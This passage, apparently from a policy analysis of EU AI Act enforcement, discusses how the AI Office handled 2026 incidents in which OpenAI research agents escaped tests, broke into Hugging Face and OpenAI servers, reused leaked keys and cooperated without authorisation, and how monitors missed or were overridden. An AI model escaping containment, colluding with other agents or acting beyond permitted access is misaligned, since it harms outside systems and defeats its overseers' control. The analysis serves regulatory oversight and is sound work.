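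A better argument for the Commission is that the exemption covers testing, and breaking into another company's servers was not part of the test. Lawmakers wanted to leave research alone while it stayed in the laboratory, but had much less reason to protect a laboratory whose experiment damages someone else's property.

A more basic problem for this argument is that Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market. The Commission's reading makes good policy, but a court might well reject it here because OpenAI never intended to place its research model on the market.

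The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent running on that model executed code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. If the model was already on the EU market in July, as it appears to have been, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. Switching off the filters around a model doesn't turn it into a different model, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it replied that it never sold the version in the test, which had reduced safeguards.

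The duty to report probably applied, but partly by chance. If only the research model had taken part, Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same harm, but the Commission would have had a much weaker claim to a report. Companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can buy them, so the same problem will come up again. Lawmakers could address it by stating in Article 2(8) that the exemption ends once a model in testing affects systems outside the company.

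The Code gives the AI Office some help in the meantime, because a signatory may have to update the Model Report of a model on the market after a serious incident or near miss involving a *similar* model. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its behaviour is relevant to the commercial model's report even if the research model has no report of its own.

### When the deadline began to run

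The Code counts the five days from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. There are four dates on which OpenAI might have had to start counting, if what its staff knew by then amounted to a serious breach:

| Date | What staff at OpenAI knew | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximately) | An agent had used a message board and reached the internet | 31 May |
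| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network | 2 July |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of the package server | 10 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 25 July |

The last date is the natural choice for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could not report its agents' connection to the attack before discovering it. OpenAI might have discovered the connection on 17 July if it had asked whether its own agents were responsible. The Code expects signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, and Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent was behind the attack.

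The third date is harder to judge. The compromise of the package server was itself a cybersecurity breach, caused by OpenAI's own agents. A strict regulator could call it serious even though it had affected only OpenAI. The report would then have been due on 10 July, the day before agents began to break into Hugging Face's servers. The AI Office could hardly have prevented the attack with one day's warning, and its enforcement powers didn't begin until August. But OpenAI would have had to explain to an outsider what had happened and why it was safe to continue, and someone writing that explanation might have discovered what the team in May and the responders in June already knew.

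The table also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers understand an incident, a company with poor internal communication gets more time than a well-run one. The AI Office could avoid this by counting from the day any responsible employee, including an on-call engineer, had the relevant facts.

### What the AI Office was told, and what it wasn't

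OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, Commission officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials added that the companies would send more information. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its incident to Hugging Face, so its notice to the Commission came well within five days of 20 July. There appears to be no public record of what the notice contained, or of whether it was a formal report under Article 55 or a less formal briefing.

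Reporting was uneven in two other OpenAI incidents. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also probed the site for security flaws. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on this incident, but ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) notes that its spokesman would not say when it arrived.

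The other case also began in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

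The wiki case may not have met the legal threshold either. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown measurable harm, and that no obvious deadline applies when a model does something unintended without clear consequences. OpenAI may have reported the incident out of caution, or because researchers had already made it public.

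These cases are close to what safety engineers call near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Under the Code, near misses can be a reason to update a Framework or a Model Report, and a report on a serious incident should include any data on near misses that seem connected to it. But signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own, so the AI Office might not learn about the warnings of May and June until after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

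A duty to report every odd thing an agent does would give the Office more reports than it could handle. According to Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems already treats "unexpected behaviors" as a possible incident, but a provider has to report one only if it leads to serious harm. A narrower rule would suit agents better. It could require companies to report whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if it does no damage outside. Such escapes should be rare, a company can define them in advance, and each one is evidence about both the model and its containment.

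### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. They must gather information about what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has, and use this to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and log analysis that protects privacy. Signatories that build their own products on the model must monitor it there too. Signatories must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model for this purpose, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

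In July 2026 the AI Office took the view that companies can use data from real use in their risk assessments. This is welcome because such data can show behaviour that tests miss. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but a million real tasks should contain about ten cases.

Finding those ten is difficult. If the company's monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its alerts will be false even if it catches all ten real cases. Küsters makes a similar point about monitors that read a model's chain of thought. A person who reads one agent's reasoning may see plainly that it is planning something it shouldn't, but a company needs a system that raises the alarm across millions of agents. Even when an alarm works, staff may let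 the run continue, as they did after the warning of 27 June.

Companies might also use the data selectively. A provider could argue that its model poses little risk because few customers have misused it, when it has only counted the misuse it noticed. The AI Office should ask for evidence of how well the monitoring works before it accepts a low count as a sign of low risk.

Measure 3.5 would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies after release and the agents were running inside OpenAI. But the company could have applied the same methods to its own research network, where thousands of agents worked every day. OpenAI now plans to use much more computing power to monitor them.

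### Rules for models and groups of agents

Under the Code, companies assess one model at a time, which makes the intrusion hard to describe because agents on two models took part in the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, also unreleased, found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take over OpenAI's package server again. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

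This supports the argument in *Regulating AI Agents*, published four months before the intrusion. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt contend that the EU's rules predate the widespread use of agents and fit them badly. They criticise the focus on separate models and systems, the reliance on industry to regulate itself, and the way the Act divides up monitoring and enforcement. The Digital Omnibus has since eased the last problem a little by giving the AI Office more of the supervision.

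Their criticism of the Code is only partly right. The Code lists "colluding" with other AI models as a tendency that can create systemic risk, and interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk. A signatory that followed it closely would have had to consider agents that cooperate without permission. But the Code doesn't specify a test for this, and ExploitGym was designed to measure how well an agent hacks a single target. The AI Office could ask signatories to run at least some of their evaluations with many agents in a shared environment, including agents built on different models, and to check for unauthorised cooperation. Given the July intrusion, those tests would need much better containment than OpenAI's had.

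## The AI Office's first requests for information

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Office could ask OpenAI what had happened but could not compel it to answer. The Office gained the power to compel answers on 2 August and used it before the end of the month.

### A year of informal dialogue

For the previous year, providers had legal duties that the Office could not enforce. The Office spent that year collecting information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

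Providers seem to have found this approach comfortable. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, calls it "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would also rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists as a backstop during the year without enforcement. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel had no members to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

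Little about the dialogues is public, so outsiders can't tell which practices they improved. The Office evidently didn't learn of every problem through them. OpenAI's agents were already getting out of their test environments in May 2026. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

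### Two sets of questions

Sources disagree about when the Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler gives 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported on them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen wrote about the Commission's aims on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may be the source of the later date.

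The number of recipients is also unclear. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. But in October Virkkunen put the number at about ten for the safety questions and about 20 for the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The spokesman had given "more than 30" as the number of companies contacted worldwide, so that figure is probably the total for both sets.

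The safety questions went to companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. Virkkunen described three topics to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and in later speeches:

- Security. The Office asked how companies protect their models and data centres, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports.
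- External evaluation. It asked how much access outside evaluators get and what the company does with safety recommendations from outside.
- Monitoring. It asked how companies follow the use of a model after releasing it.

All three topics concern the company's conduct, and a provider can answer without giving the Office access to its model. The question about outside recommendations comes closest to connecting that conduct with the model's behaviour, because the answer should show whether the company changes anything after bad test results.

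The Office also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. Her claim goes further than the text of the Act, since only the Code explicitly requires outside experts.

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. These cases are much easier for the Office to decide than the safety cases, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, while judging whether a sandbox is strong enough takes specialists. The first formal finding of a breach might therefore concern copyright, even though the safety questions attracted most of the attention.

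### What a "simple" request requires

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider. When the Office supervises AI *systems*, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, it can send a simple request that the company may ignore. The company risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Office has to adopt a formal decision.

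Article 91, which covers *models*, doesn't make this distinction. A request under it must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, and the provider must supply the information. In practice, a provider that didn't answer probably wouldn't be fined immediately. Euractiv describes a procedure in which the Commission sends a second request and fines the company only if that also goes unanswered.

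Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. An honest account of poor testing does not break this rule, but it could become evidence that the provider breached its duty to evaluate the model, for which the Commission can also fine it. A provider with weak evaluations therefore has a reason to tell the Office as little as it can without making its answer incomplete.

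The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

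Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for withholding information or access as for other breaches, and Mondaq reads it that way too. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, apparently by mistake. Those figures come from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. If the 1% maximum applied, a company that expected a 3% fine for admitting the truth would pay less by misleading the Office.

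### The answers and the second round

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what providers told it.

By 9 November all the companies had answered the safety questions, and the Office was analysing the replies. It had already sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Office asked how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

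Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but still had no full picture, partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, this limits what the Office can learn by asking. A company can answer every question truthfully and still leave out an escape it never noticed, as Anthropic would have done if asked about breaches before it reviewed its old test runs.

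News reports have sometimes described these steps as an investigation. According to Constantin, Euronews used the word in October and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, which the Office judged insufficient. But on 9 November Virkkunen still described investigations as a step the Commission could take after requests for information. By early December 2026 there was no publicly known evaluation of a model under Article 92, no formal proceedings against a provider of a general-purpose model, and no fine.

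### From documents to the model

The Commission's powers over these providers form a rough ladder:

| Article | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office | The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or belongs in the strictest tier |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and other information | It wants to check whether a provider complies |
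| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model, itself or through independent experts | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission requires a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It has found a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | The Commission fines the provider | The provider has broken the rules, or refused information, access or measures, intentionally or negligently |

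The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents. To check compliance, it may evaluate a company's model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough. This saves both sides a good deal of work when the documents are sufficient. It also means that the Office sees the company's own account before it evaluates the model.

When the Office investigates a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, it can evaluate the model without first showing that the documents were inadequate. An alert can therefore lead to an evaluation sooner, even though the panel can't give orders.

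Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the Office's own evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A company's worrying description of its model is not enough for this order. Article 93 does not state the same condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, but the Commission would struggle to defend such a drastic step in court without strong evidence.

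Before it demands access or measures, the Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. For example, a developer might promise to keep an independent monitor running during every cyber evaluation. If it broke that promise, the Commission could fine it without having to prove that the original arrangements were unlawful.

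### How far an evaluation can reach

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the details of Article 92. The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API, or for access to its source code, weights, or hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while its evaluators work with the model. The access may include everything that the provider's employees have, and the provider may not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

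That goes beyond the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators, under which the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission can also have a provider switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the tests secret.

With such access, the Office could check some of the answers it received in the autumn. If a company writes that its agents can't leave their sandbox and that its monitor would catch any attempt, the documents would show how the company designed the sandbox and the monitor. To find out whether they work, someone has to test them with a capable agent in the sandbox, which access to the hosting infrastructure might allow.

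The Office has much less power to examine the company itself. For AI systems that it supervises, such as the chatbot mentioned earlier, it can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there, as Mondaq explains. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models. The Office can demand a model's weights, but it can't visit the developer's office to ask the on-call engineer why an evaluation continued after an alarm. This is odd for a law whose duties mostly bind the company. The Office might be able to work around this limit when the same developer makes both a product and its model, but that wouldn't help much with a research model that has no product.

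If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the implementing act also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. For example, it can keep a model off the market. Fines take longer because the provider gets at least 21 days to comment on the preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file.

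The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, or five years from the day the breach ends if it is ongoing. For the July intrusion, the deadline would be the summer of 2031. But Article 101 didn't apply until 2 August 2026, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything that was over by then. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after that date, such as an incomplete report that the company never corrected.

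### Who would do the work

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* lists 40 people working on AI safety in June. A Commission official told Soares in late July that the safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34, out of 145 in the Office, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The three safety figures probably describe roughly the same team at different times.

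If that team has about ten leading developers to supervise, it has fewer than four people for each. They have to read Frameworks, Model Reports and their updates, incident reports, and now the answers to the August requests. If the Office evaluated one model for all four of the Code's fixed risks, and assigned five people to each risk for the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate, the work would occupy more than half the safety team for a month. The developer might release a new model before they finished.

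The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Outside experts add to the capacity of the Office's own staff. The scientific panel has 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and most of them work in academia. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about losing control of models and how well people can still monitor them. The panel is a good source of advice and alerts, but its members have other jobs and can't replace a permanent team of evaluators.

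The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces his appointment and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The channel may be as useful as several extra evaluators, because employees can tell the Office about incidents their company leaves out of its reports.

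The Office can hire contractors to do the testing. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract is for evaluating AI agents. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, for a particular evaluation. When appointing them, it must take into account any contracts they had with a provider during at least the previous twelve months.

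That condition is sensible, but it affects some of the best-qualified people. Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's study of the July intrusion, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research both sit on the panel, and both organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The Commission would have to weigh those ties before asking either to evaluate an OpenAI model. Fewer evaluators will be free to work for the regulator as more of them work inside the companies.

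### How firmly to enforce

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to focus its small staff on the developers of the most capable models, and to look into biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a disaster.

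In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote a second letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They asked that the Commission follow up its requests with every enforcement step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify this. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

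The Office argues that dialogue can clear up questions and improve a company's practices without a formal dispute. An engineer will probably talk more freely about a weak safeguard if the conversation isn't part of a case against the company. Dialogue also takes fewer staff than a legal fight with a company that can afford excellent lawyers. Rewarding companies that cooperate gives others a reason to cooperate too. Virkkunen said some providers received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

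The events of 2026 weaken this case but don't refute it. Dialogue works well when a company knows about a problem and is willing to discuss it, but much less well when the company hasn't noticed it. More formal questions have the same weakness, so the letter writers' demand for verification seems better justified than their demand for fines.

An early fine over the July intrusion could backfire. The Commission would have to defend it against the objections that the Act exempts research before release and that the power to fine came too late to cover the intrusion. If the Commission lost, every developer would know that internal testing was outside its authority. Evaluating a model that is clearly on the EU market would carry less legal risk, and the Office would learn something whatever the result.

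The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, supports a middle course. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, and against several other platforms later. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office has asked such questions but published no findings. It also has fewer staff and less enforcement experience than the platform team had.

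Any large fine would probably fall on an American company, and the US government has made clear that it would object. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google in July, under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite such threats. There is no public evidence that the threats have held back the AI Office, but a regulator that had softened its approach because of them would be unlikely to say so.

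American pressure on the Commission may be easing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and several American states are investigating AI incidents themselves. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU now hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely. The Commission may therefore fear retaliation less than it did in July, but seeking that agreement gives it a new reason to avoid a public quarrel with Washington.
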